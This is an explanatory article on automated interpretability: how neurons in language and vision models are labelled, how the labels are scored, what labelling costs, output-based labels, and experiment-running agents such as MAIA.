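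The real experiments covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels. The tasks included converting units, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the highest-ranked ones, starting with 1% of them and working up to all of them:

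- by OpenAI's labels and scores for the concept
- by how strongly the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words in the test inputs
- at random

Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Choosing by label did better than chance only for numbers, and even then it did much worse than ranking neurons by their activations. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words produced 80% of the effect of swapping them all.

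The success of the ranking by activations shows that some neurons matter much more than others for these tasks and that the labels failed to identify them. However, the comparison favours that ranking, because it used the same inputs on which the swaps took place. Also, a neuron labelled "numbers" might do something with numbers that is unrelated to converting miles. Huang and colleagues accept that a failed task can weaken the case for a label but not refute it.

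They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The groups that did change it contained hundreds of neurons, which they take as a sign that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining what a model does. Even a correctly labelled neuron may be too small a part of the computation to have a visible effect alone.

### Labels that need explaining

Some labels are hard to test because their meaning is unclear. One of OpenAI's labels, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean the ingredients of pizza, Italian food in general, or both. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to".

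Someone who finds an ambiguous label in a file of 307,200 can't ask for clarification. The simulator has to choose one interpretation of the label, and if it is the same model as the explainer, it may well choose the intended one when a human reader would not. The label would then score well but still mislead the person using it.

Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language instead, such as a programming language. That would suit the "don't stop" neuron, since a one-line rule could specify the word "stop" and the words that must come before it. A rule for the "had" neuron would probably be much harder to write, because that neuron depends on whether a statement is hypothetical.

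## Cutting the cost of labelling a whole language model

OpenAI described its procedure for labelling GPT-2 XL, a small model, as "quite compute intensive". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each may need two labels, one for each pole. Since 2023 researchers have shortened the explainer's prompt, replaced simulation with simpler tests, and trained small models to write and score labels. The price of running a language model has also fallen steeply, which has probably saved more money than any of these methods.

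### What one label costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher price for the text it writes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes its labels in a structured language instead of ordinary prose, gives a formula for the cost of one label. In simpler notation, it is

cost = p(I + E) + qO

where I is the number of tokens in the instructions and worked examples, E is the number in the evidence about the neuron, and O is the number in the label. The prices per token are p for input and q for output. Scoring adds further calls, and the same formula gives the cost of each.

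Anthropic's cheapest model in late 2026 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to the company's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The table applies these prices to token counts from earlier projects. The explainer's input is 2,338 tokens, the average length of OpenAI's original prompt as Lee and colleagues measured it, and its output is 30 tokens, the average in tests by the research group EleutherAI. For scoring, the table uses Paulo and colleagues' figures for detection on 100 passages.

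| Part of the work | Tokens per label | Cost per label | Cost for 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer input | 2,338 | $0.00023 | $107 |
| Explainer output | 30 | $0.00002 | $7 |
| Scoring input | 17,000 | $0.00170 | $780 |
| Scoring output | 240 | $0.00012 | $55 |
| Total | 19,608 | $0.00207 | $949 |

Scoring accounts for 88% of the total. Explaining takes one call, while scoring takes 20, each containing five passages and repeating the instructions and the label. Labelling both poles would double the total to about $1,900, but Anthropic's 50% discount for batch jobs would bring it back to $949. These figures are approximate, because models differ in how they split text into tokens, and they leave out the cost of running the subject model to record its activations.

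OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists a 2023 version of GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the explainer's calls alone would cost about $33,000 for the same neurons, compared with $114 in the table.

Real projects also spent most of their money on scoring. When Lee and colleagues tested five prompt formats with GPT-3.5 models, they spent about $2.50 per 1,000 neurons on writing the labels and $80 on simulating and scoring them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) labels the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for about $0.0235 each. It uses GPT-5.2 to write labels and GPT-5 mini, which costs a seventh as much per token, to test them. Testing still accounts for about 58% of the cost because it uses 22,650 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens per feature, compared with 4,000 and 200 for writing the label.

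### Shorter prompts for the explainer

OpenAI's list of tokens and activations took about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives:

- **Summary** gives the plain text, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most.
- **Highlight** puts square brackets around those tokens in the text.
- **Highlight Summary** does both.
- **Activation Value + Highlight Summary** also gives the activations of the listed tokens.

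They scored the labels by simulation, using both random neurons and neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. In the blind test mentioned earlier, they also rated labels for the neurons above 0.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Simulation score, GPT-4 as explainer | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
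| Original | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Activation Value + Highlight Summary | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four shorter formats beat the original, and Summary did best. With GPT-4, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Lee and colleagues give the example of a neuron in layer 36 that responds to the word "to". GPT-3.5 produced "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" from the original prompt, which the raters scored 1.4. It produced "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'" from the Summary prompt, which they scored 4.8.

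Using the Summary format in the earlier calculation would reduce the cost of the explainer's input from $107 to $44, a saving of less than 7% of the total. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer would save more, and the Summary prompt makes this practical because it brought GPT-3.5 level with GPT-4 on random neurons. Lee and colleagues paid $2.50 per 1,000 neurons to write labels in all five formats with GPT-3.5, and $200 with GPT-4.

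Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, also found that marking the important tokens gave better labels than listing every activation. Their explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The labels got worse when they asked it to reason step by step before answering or gave it more worked examples. Paulo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning took much longer and did not improve the labels significantly.

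Giving the explainer more passages or using a larger explainer improves labels only up to a point. When Paulo and colleagues increased the number of passages from 10 to 40, the median detection score rose from 0.71 to 0.74, but 60 passages did no better. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B had a median score of 0.70, while those from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person all scored 0.74 or 0.75.

### Detection and fuzzing

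Simulation needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues, mostly at EleutherAI, proposed tests that need only a yes or no for each passage.

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five short passages in random order, and must identify which ones activate the neuron. For the imagined neuron for units of weight or volume, it should answer yes to "add two cups of flour" and no to "the bus leaves at noon". If a label leads to the right answer for 70 of 100 activating passages and 90 of 100 non-activating passages, its score is 0.80, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

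In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the right ones are marked. For this neuron, "add two [cups] of flour" is marked correctly and "add two cups of [flour]" is not. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the label identifies the right tokens, while detection tests whether it identifies the right kind of passage.

A label can score well on one test and poorly on the other. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature whose label, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs are so common that the label hardly helped it pick out the right passages.

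The table compares these tests with simulation and with an even cheaper test that uses a small embedding model to measure how similar each passage is to the label. The costs are for scoring 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every test except the embedding one. Agreement is a rank correlation, where 1 means that two measures rank the labels in the same order.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
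|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 104,900 | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |

Fuzzing costs about a fifth as much as simulation, and its scores match human ratings more closely, although those ratings cover only 81 labels. Detection scores match the human ratings about as well as simulation scores do, so detection's weaker agreement with simulation is not a strong reason to reject it.

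The $3,600 estimate for simulation is also based on OpenAI's one-prompt shortcut, which doesn't work with the leading closed models. Without it, simulation would cost $18,700 with Llama 3.1 70B and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $5,500, though Llama gave similar detection scores for a tenth of the price.

The price of these tests depends on how many passages they use. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million SAE features from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Such estimates rely on published prices that cover only five scored passages per feature. If a label's true score is 0.75, the typical error from chance alone is about 0.19 with five passages and 0.04 with 100. Five passages are enough to estimate the average score over thousands of features, but not to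 tell whether a particular label is good.

The yes-or-no tests also have weaknesses. EleutherAI found that its scorer was very poor at recognising wrongly marked passages in fuzzing, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. Detection can be too easy, because the scorer may guess the answer from a passage's topic. Neither test checks how strongly a neuron fires. This omission matters less for SAE features, which are usually at zero, than for neurons.

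Paulo and colleagues also compared neurons with SAE features in the same models. To make the neurons sparser, they counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 most active on a given token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median detection score was 0.53 for neurons and 0.83 for features of the best SAE. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the scores were 0.59 and 0.74. Random labels scored 0.51, so by this test the labels for Llama's neurons were little better than random ones.

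That verdict may be too harsh, because the test passages came from across the activation range, and a short label might still describe a neuron's strongest activations well. Choi and colleagues tested mainly strong activations in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model and got much better results.

### Training small models to write and score labels

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, labelled both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew their excerpts from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. For each label, they gave the explainer 10 to 20 of the excerpts that most strongly activated the pole being labelled.

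The most effective improvement was to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best. Five attempts at labelling one neuron in the last layer included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which had a simulation score of 0.01, and a label about capital letters, which scored 0.28. Another label, which described the tokens as fragments like "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A pipeline that wrote only one label could easily have missed this pattern, and the neuron would have seemed to have no clear theme.

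Scoring all 25 candidates with a large simulator would take a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the activations directly from a label and an excerpt. The trained simulator doesn't need worked examples or a placeholder after each token, so its prompts are much shorter.

Training a simulator requires accurate labels, but the researchers needed a simulator to find out which labels were accurate. They therefore trained it twice. They trained the first version on randomly chosen candidate labels, used it to pick the best candidates for a new set of neurons, and trained the second version on those.

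The researchers also trained the explainer by distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. For 2,000 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate labels per pole, and the simulator picked the best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning label directly. They estimate that the original model would need 150 candidates to match what the fine-tuned one achieves with 50. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the fine-tuned model's best labels for 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

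An open model with 8 billion parameters can therefore write better labels than GPT-4o-mini, at least when this simulator is used to score them. GPT-4o-mini is the cheaper version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that the open model would also beat GPT-4o or the original GPT-4.

For 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues compared labels from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with labels written by a human expert, who was one of the researchers. The automated labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, while the expert's labels averaged 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise each label, and took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, labelling both poles of every neuron would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

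The comparison favoured the automated labels in two ways. The explainer had 25 attempts at each label, while the expert made three on average. The simulator had also been trained on labels much like the explainer's. When a larger Llama model without that training was used as the simulator, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated labels then scored higher for 65 of the 100 neurons, down from 75.

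As in OpenAI's top-and-random scoring, a label could score well and still fail on weaker activations. For example, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Their scores also aren't comparable with OpenAI's average of about 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, because the subject model, the texts and the simulator all differed.

The whole job cost about $21,100, or $0.046 per neuron. This doesn't include training the models or running Llama over the texts to find the excerpts.

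| Part of the work | Amount | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the candidates | 50.8 billion input tokens and 0.6 billion output tokens | $15,951 | 76% |
| Scoring them | 2,891 GPU hours | $5,174 | 24% |

Here writing the labels cost more than scoring them, even though every candidate needed a score. The small simulator made scoring cheap, while the explainer read about 2,200 tokens for each of 50 candidates per neuron. At Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $5,400, or half that in batches. Scoring would once again account for about half the total cost or more.

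Choi and colleagues released the labels for all 458,752 neurons, along with the small Llama explainer. They generated these labels with the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini because they could run it faster than the Llama version, which they had to run on their own GPUs. New users can't repeat this step exactly, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts them, but they can still use or retrain an open explainer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains five open models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and tests how an explainer's size, design and training affect the result.

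### Choosing a method

The right method depends on how many labels someone needs and what happens if one is wrong. The costs below are rough. The first two rows use Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, and the others use prices researchers reported.

| Purpose of the labels | Suitable method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neurons worth a closer look | One label per pole from a small model, with no scoring | $0.0001 per label |
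| Comparing layers or models | The same, plus detection and fuzzing on a random sample of neurons | $0.004 per label tested |
| Choosing neurons to edit | Many candidates and a trained scorer, or an agent that tests and revises its label | $0.006 to $0.05 per neuron or feature |
| Supporting a claim about one neuron | Experiments on the neuron and ratings from people | $2 or more per label, plus a researcher's time |

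Unscored labels for both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about $100, and the released labels are free. When a researcher uses labels to search for neurons, a wrong label usually wastes only a few minutes, because the researcher will look at the neuron's activations anyway. The greater risk is that a poor label makes the search miss a relevant neuron, so it helps to search the top-activating examples as well.

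Comparing layers or models doesn't require every label to be right, because individual errors partly average out. Scoring the labels of 5,000 randomly chosen neurons with detection and fuzzing would cost about $20. The comparison has to use the same texts, explainer and scorer throughout, or the differences may come from the pipeline.

Editing a model requires more precise labels, because changing a neuron affects everything it responds to, including anything its label leaves out. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that an agent that tests and revises its label cost $0.0061 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, compared with $0.0002 for a single attempt. The revised label ranked above the first attempt for about 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages probably overstate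 the improvement, because the agent guided its revisions with the same measures used to rank the labels.

If a safety decision or a published claim depends on one label, the cost of a few model calls hardly matters. Human ratings are also affordable for a small number of neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* reduced the estimated cost of a large study of vision neurons from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative images for people to rate and combining their ratings statistically. Its target was about $2.20 per label, enough for three people to rate each of 180 images. The same check on a language model would probably cost more, because reading text takes longer than looking at images.

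Someone studying a particular behaviour can also save money by labelling fewer units. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, an average prompt activated transcoder features 4,188 times across a small Llama model. Labelling every active feature would cost up to $98 per prompt. The method first estimates how much each feature contributes to the output and keeps at most 100, which cuts the cost to $2.35. Because it selects features before labelling them, a bad label can't make it overlook an important one.

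## Describing what a neuron does to the model's output

A label that describes only when a neuron fires is little help to someone who wants to change a model's output. To make a model produce less text about war, for example, a researcher has to find the neurons that promote such text, regardless of what makes them fire. Huang and colleagues' swapping experiment suggested that input labels are a poor guide to which neurons have such effects.

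### Reading an output vector as tokens

A neuron's output vector is scaled by its activation and added to the running state. The vector itself is fixed after training, so a researcher can study it without running any text through the model.

In its last step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. It stores a list of numbers for each token, multiplies that list entry by entry with the final running state, and adds the products to get the token's score. The higher the score, the more likely the token is to come next. A researcher can do the same calculation with the neuron's output vector alone to see which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers.

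A tiny model might have a running state of three numbers and a neuron whose output vector is (3, −2, 2) and which fires on quantities in recipes.

| Token | Token's list | Product with the output vector | Change in score at activation 0.5 | Change in score at activation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cups | (1, 0, 0.5) | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| the | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| miles | (0, 1, 0) | −2 | −1 | +1 |

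A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. At an activation of 0.5, the neuron raises the score of "cups" by 3 relative to "miles", which makes the ratio of their probabilities about 20 times as large. At −0.5, the neuron has the opposite effect. In models whose activations can be strongly negative, the tokens a neuron promotes therefore depend on the sign of its activation.

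### Two ways to write an output label

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an automated pipeline in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They compared the usual input-based method, which they call MaxAct, with two output-based methods.

The first, VocabProj, projects the output vector onto the vocabulary. If v is the output vector and W is the table of token lists, the token scores are

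w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales the model's running state before the last step. GPT-4o mini then receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description.

The second, TokenChange, measures the neuron's effect by experiment. The researchers run 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each through the model and record the score of every possible next token at every position. They then run the prompts again with the neuron's activation fixed at a high value throughout, and average the change in each token's score. They give the explainer the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. Unlike VocabProj, which assumes that the vector reaches the last step unchanged, TokenChange also captures what the later layers do with it.

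Input and output labels can differ greatly. In one example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the input label would be about competition in business and finance, while the output label would be about war. Together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers' blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes an SAE feature that fires on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "day", "week" and "year". It seems to help the model write phrases like "election year".

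Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 SAE features by hand. The two labels were similar for 41 features, described different but compatible aspects of 23, and had no clear connection for 13. For the other 23, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the MaxAct label. All 100 features had labels that passed both tests described below, so the two labels probably disagree more often among features in general.

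### Testing each kind of label

The input test resembles the one Huang and colleagues used. A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the neuron more on average. The test is lenient because a useless label should pass about half the time.

The output test amplifies the neuron while the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". Each prompt is run at four amplification strengths, which gives 12 short texts. Amplifying two other randomly chosen units gives two more sets of 12. A judge model is given the label and all three sets and has to pick the set that came from the labelled neuron, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

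The table shows the input results for 2,560 neurons, 80 from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The margin of error is between one and two percentage points. The second row uses the labels that Choi and colleagues released.

| Evidence behind the label | Labels that passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top-activating texts (MaxAct) | 85.6% |
| Top-activating texts, best of many candidates | 89.8% |
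| Output vector (VocabProj) | 71.2% |
| Effect of amplifying the neuron (TokenChange) | 74.0% |
| VocabProj and TokenChange evidence in one prompt | 72.4% |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 86.2% |
| All three labels joined together | 84.9% |

Labels from the output methods therefore carry information about when a neuron fires, even though the explainer was given no texts that activate the neuron. This makes sense if neurons often promote words related to the ones that activate them. But adding output evidence to the input evidence made no clear difference, since the gap between 86.2% and 85.6% is within the margin of error.

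The order reversed on the output test, where VocabProj and TokenChange beat both MaxAct and Choi and colleagues' carefully selected labels. For SAE features of the running state in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the judge picked the right set 56.5% of the time with VocabProj labels, 54.9% with TokenChange labels and 49.2% with MaxAct labels. Combining all three methods did better still, and joining the finished labels worked best. Using a language model to merge the labels into a single summary gave worse results on both tests. A pipeline that produces both kinds of label should therefore store them side by side.

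Even the best methods scored only about 45% to 50% on MLP layers, compared with about 66% on features of the running state. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the running state only gradually, so its units are harder to use for steering. VocabProj also did worse in early layers than in late ones.

The output test favours the output methods in much the same way that simulation favours labels written from activating texts. TokenChange and the test both amplify the neuron. TokenChange then lists the tokens that become more likely, while the test checks the resulting text. Neither shows what the neuron does at its ordinary activations, when its effect is much smaller and many other neurons fire too.

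### How much the output methods save

VocabProj needs one matrix multiplication per neuron, the same one the model does whenever it predicts a token. Projecting all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would therefore take less computing than running the model on half a million tokens. By comparison, Choi and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens of web text for activating examples.

How much computation TokenChange saves depends on how many neurons are being labelled. For one neuron, the model processes only 1,024 tokens with the neuron amplified. But TokenChange requires a separate run for each neuron, while a single pass through a dataset records the activations of every neuron. Labelling every neuron in the Llama model with TokenChange would mean processing about 470 million tokens. That is less than 5% of Choi and colleagues' web text, but about 120 times the 3.8 million tokens in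 OpenAI's sample for GPT-2 XL.

Both methods also shorten the explainer's prompt. VocabProj gives the explainer a list of 100 tokens as evidence and TokenChange gives it 40, while Choi and colleagues' explainer processed about 2,200 tokens for each candidate label. Testing an output label takes more compute than writing it, because the judge must process 36 generated texts.

Output-based methods can also suggest inputs that a probing dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features that had never activated on the texts in a public database, and built prompts from each feature's output tokens and label. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features, but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained just one real token after the beginning-of-sequence token, so they may not resemble anything the model normally reads. The same method could help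 find the rarer inputs that activate a neuron.

### One output for unrelated inputs

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have an output with a single meaning. In November 2026 Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used this possibility to re-examine why researchers had moved away from neurons. Their work, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tests three objections:

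- A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs.
- The way a model represents a concept can change from one layer to another, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.
- Facts seem to be spread across many neurons, which would make them hard to find or edit.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, a technique that Anthropic had published earlier. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each input of a calculation on each of its outputs. For each layer, the J-lens estimates how a change in the running state affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many different contexts, as the blogger thezvi explains in *No Space Like J-Space*. If J is this average table for a neuron's layer, v the neuron's output vector and *a* its activation, the lens gives roughly

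change in token scores ≈ *a* · J v

VocabProj, by contrast, treats every layer as if it were the last. The J-lens allows for later layers, but only for their average effect.

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the token "John" both when the model recalls the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The output is the same in both cases, but someone who looked only at the inputs would see software and scripture, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The automated input label from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention "John".

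The neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. The model computes the activation by multiplying two numbers. The first acts as a gate and is close to zero unless the neuron's gate weights match the running state. The second can be positive or negative, and for this neuron it is negative whenever the gate is open. The model therefore adds the neuron's output vector in reverse, which makes "John" more likely. A researcher who read the vector in its original direction would wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

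Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron has only one output vector, so it can't add one concept in text about software and another in text about scripture unless its activation changes sign. The vector could still mix two unrelated concepts and add both each time, but the finding suggests that this is rare. This is compatible with the low scores that OpenAI found for GPT-2 XL, because those scores measured how well a label predicts when a neuron fires, not what the neuron adds to the output. The finding doesn't imply that 99% of neurons have a clear meaning, since the 99% would include any neuron whose vector promotes nothing recognisable.

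*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can meet one but not another. One criterion is that the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, and another is that it plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron appears to meet the second but not the first.

To test the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, a researcher can compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 by comparing their vectors directly, without translating between layers. VocabProj's poor results in early layers seem to conflict with this finding, but both can be right if most layers share a way of representing concepts that differs somewhat from the one the last step uses, or if the early layers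 are exceptions.

On the third objection, they agree that facts are spread across many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, which fits Huang and colleagues' failure to find any task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it.

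### Effects that pass through later layers

An output vector is easiest to interpret when little processing happens between the neuron and the model's output. The "John" neuron is in one of the last of its model's 32 layers, and the neuron that completes "st" with "rag", described earlier, is in its model's last layer. An early neuron may affect the output mostly by making other neurons fire or by changing which earlier tokens the attention layers use. For instance, if OpenAI's full-stop neuron helps the model count sentences, the effect might appear only many tokens later, and a list of likely next tokens would not show it.

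Averaging over contexts can also hide an effect. Suppose a neuron raises the score of "bank" by 2 in texts about money and lowers it by 2 in texts about rivers. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the average effect is zero, and the J-lens would show no effect on "bank" even though the neuron changes its score in both. TokenChange has the same weakness because it averages over its 32 prompts.

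Researchers can study these effects by tracing which later units use a neuron's output on a particular input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built a pipeline that does this for MLP neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also trace how later neurons use a neuron's output and compare the neuron's role across contexts. Tracing takes more work than reading a vector once, and its results can differ between inputs.

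The methods can also produce misleading lists of tokens. The LessWrong post *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes an attempt to reproduce the J-lens, which found that a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. In one comparison, the J-lens appeared to win in 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across all prompts were only nine different tokens, all generic filler. The replication tested readings of the whole running state in a small, old model, so it doesn't contradict Shone and Dunlap's results for neurons. But it is a reason to compare a neuron's top tokens with those of other neurons before treating them as its meaning.

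Some neurons may have effects that no token expresses well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text. Their labels also don't separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. For a neuron with two poles, a more useful record would list what makes it fire at each pole and which tokens it promotes there.

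## Letting an AI agent run experiments on a neuron

Most of the methods described so far record a neuron's activations once, and the explainer can only use the examples in the probing dataset. For the earlier neuron whose top images all show planes against the sky, a dataset without planes indoors isn't enough to tell what the neuron responds to. A researcher would find or make a picture of a plane indoors and run it through the network. An AI agent can do the same. An agent here is a language model or vision-language model that can write and run code, look at the results and decide what to try next.

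Describe-and-Dissect tests labels with generated pictures, and OpenAI's method revises its labels. An agent can go further by testing and revising a label many times and choosing a different kind of test each time.

### Changing one thing at a time

The agent proposes a label, makes or edits an input to test it, measures the neuron's activation, and revises the label if the result doesn't fit. Suppose it starts with "planes in the sky" and gets these invented results:

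| Test image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Plane against a blue sky | 8.0 |
| The same plane in a hangar | 0.9 |
| Blue sky with no plane | 7.6 |
| Blue wall | 7.1 |
| Grey sky | 1.2 |

The neuron almost stops firing when the plane is shown indoors, and it fires nearly as strongly at an empty blue sky as at one with the plane in it, so the plane hardly matters. The wall and the grey sky show that the neuron responds to blue and not to sky. The agent would change the label to "large areas of blue" and might test small blue objects next. The two pictures of the plane are especially useful because they differ only in setting, and top-activating examples rarely include such pairs.

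### MAIA's tools

The best-known agent for vision neurons is MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. It runs on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that takes in both images and text. GPT-4V receives instructions for a small library of functions and writes Python programs that combine them. The functions can:

- retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation images that most activate the neuron, with everything darkened except the regions where it fires
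- generate images from a written description, using Stable Diffusion
- edit an image according to an instruction such as "replace the dog with a lion"
- measure the neuron's activation on any image and show where it fired
- ask a second copy of GPT-4V to describe some images or say what they have in common
- save results for later experiments

The instructions tell the agent to list several hypotheses, test all of them, and stop only when it is confident. It then writes a description and a short label. If the neuron responds to several concepts, the description should list them all, joined by "OR".

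MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from the laboratory that built MAIA, describes how the agent studied one neuron. The images that activated the neuron most showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. The agent proposed that the neuron responds to facial expressions, chins or neckties, then generated and edited pictures to test each idea separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. If the edit left the face unchanged, neither the chin nor the expression can explain the rise. The original photographs couldn't have shown this, because chins and ties appeared in them together.

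### Comparing MAIA with other methods and with experts

Real neurons have no known correct labels, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons. Each is a program that runs an object detector for a given concept and returns the detector's confidence as its activation. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

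Paid judges saw the correct answer and two labels, and chose the label that matched the answer better. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53%. The experts were interpretability researchers who labelled a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as the agent. Real neurons are often harder to describe than those in the test, which covers only concepts that the detector can recognise and so excludes simple edges and abstract shapes, such as the spokes shared by flowers and bicycle wheels.

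For real neurons, the researchers tested whether a label predicts which new images will activate the neuron. They sampled 100 neurons from each of three networks and labelled them with MAIA and MILAN, while experts again labelled a quarter of them. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron and seven of unrelated images. The researchers pooled the descriptions from all the labels, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. The image generator DALL-E 3 then generated images from the chosen descriptions. Pooling makes the test stricter because, if a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the label mentions only trains, a picture of a dog may be among the supposedly unrelated images and activate the neuron.

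The table gives average activations for two of the networks, the second of which is the part of CLIP that processes images. It includes the CLIP-Dissect results that Rott Shaham and colleagues report in an appendix.

| Method | ResNet-152, matching images | ResNet-152, unrelated images | CLIP, matching images | CLIP, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.42 | 2.79 | 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 | 1.14 | 3.36 | 1.55 |
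| MAIA | 3.50 | 1.33 | 3.41 | 1.75 |
| Human experts | 4.15 | 1.34 | 3.29 | 1.89 |

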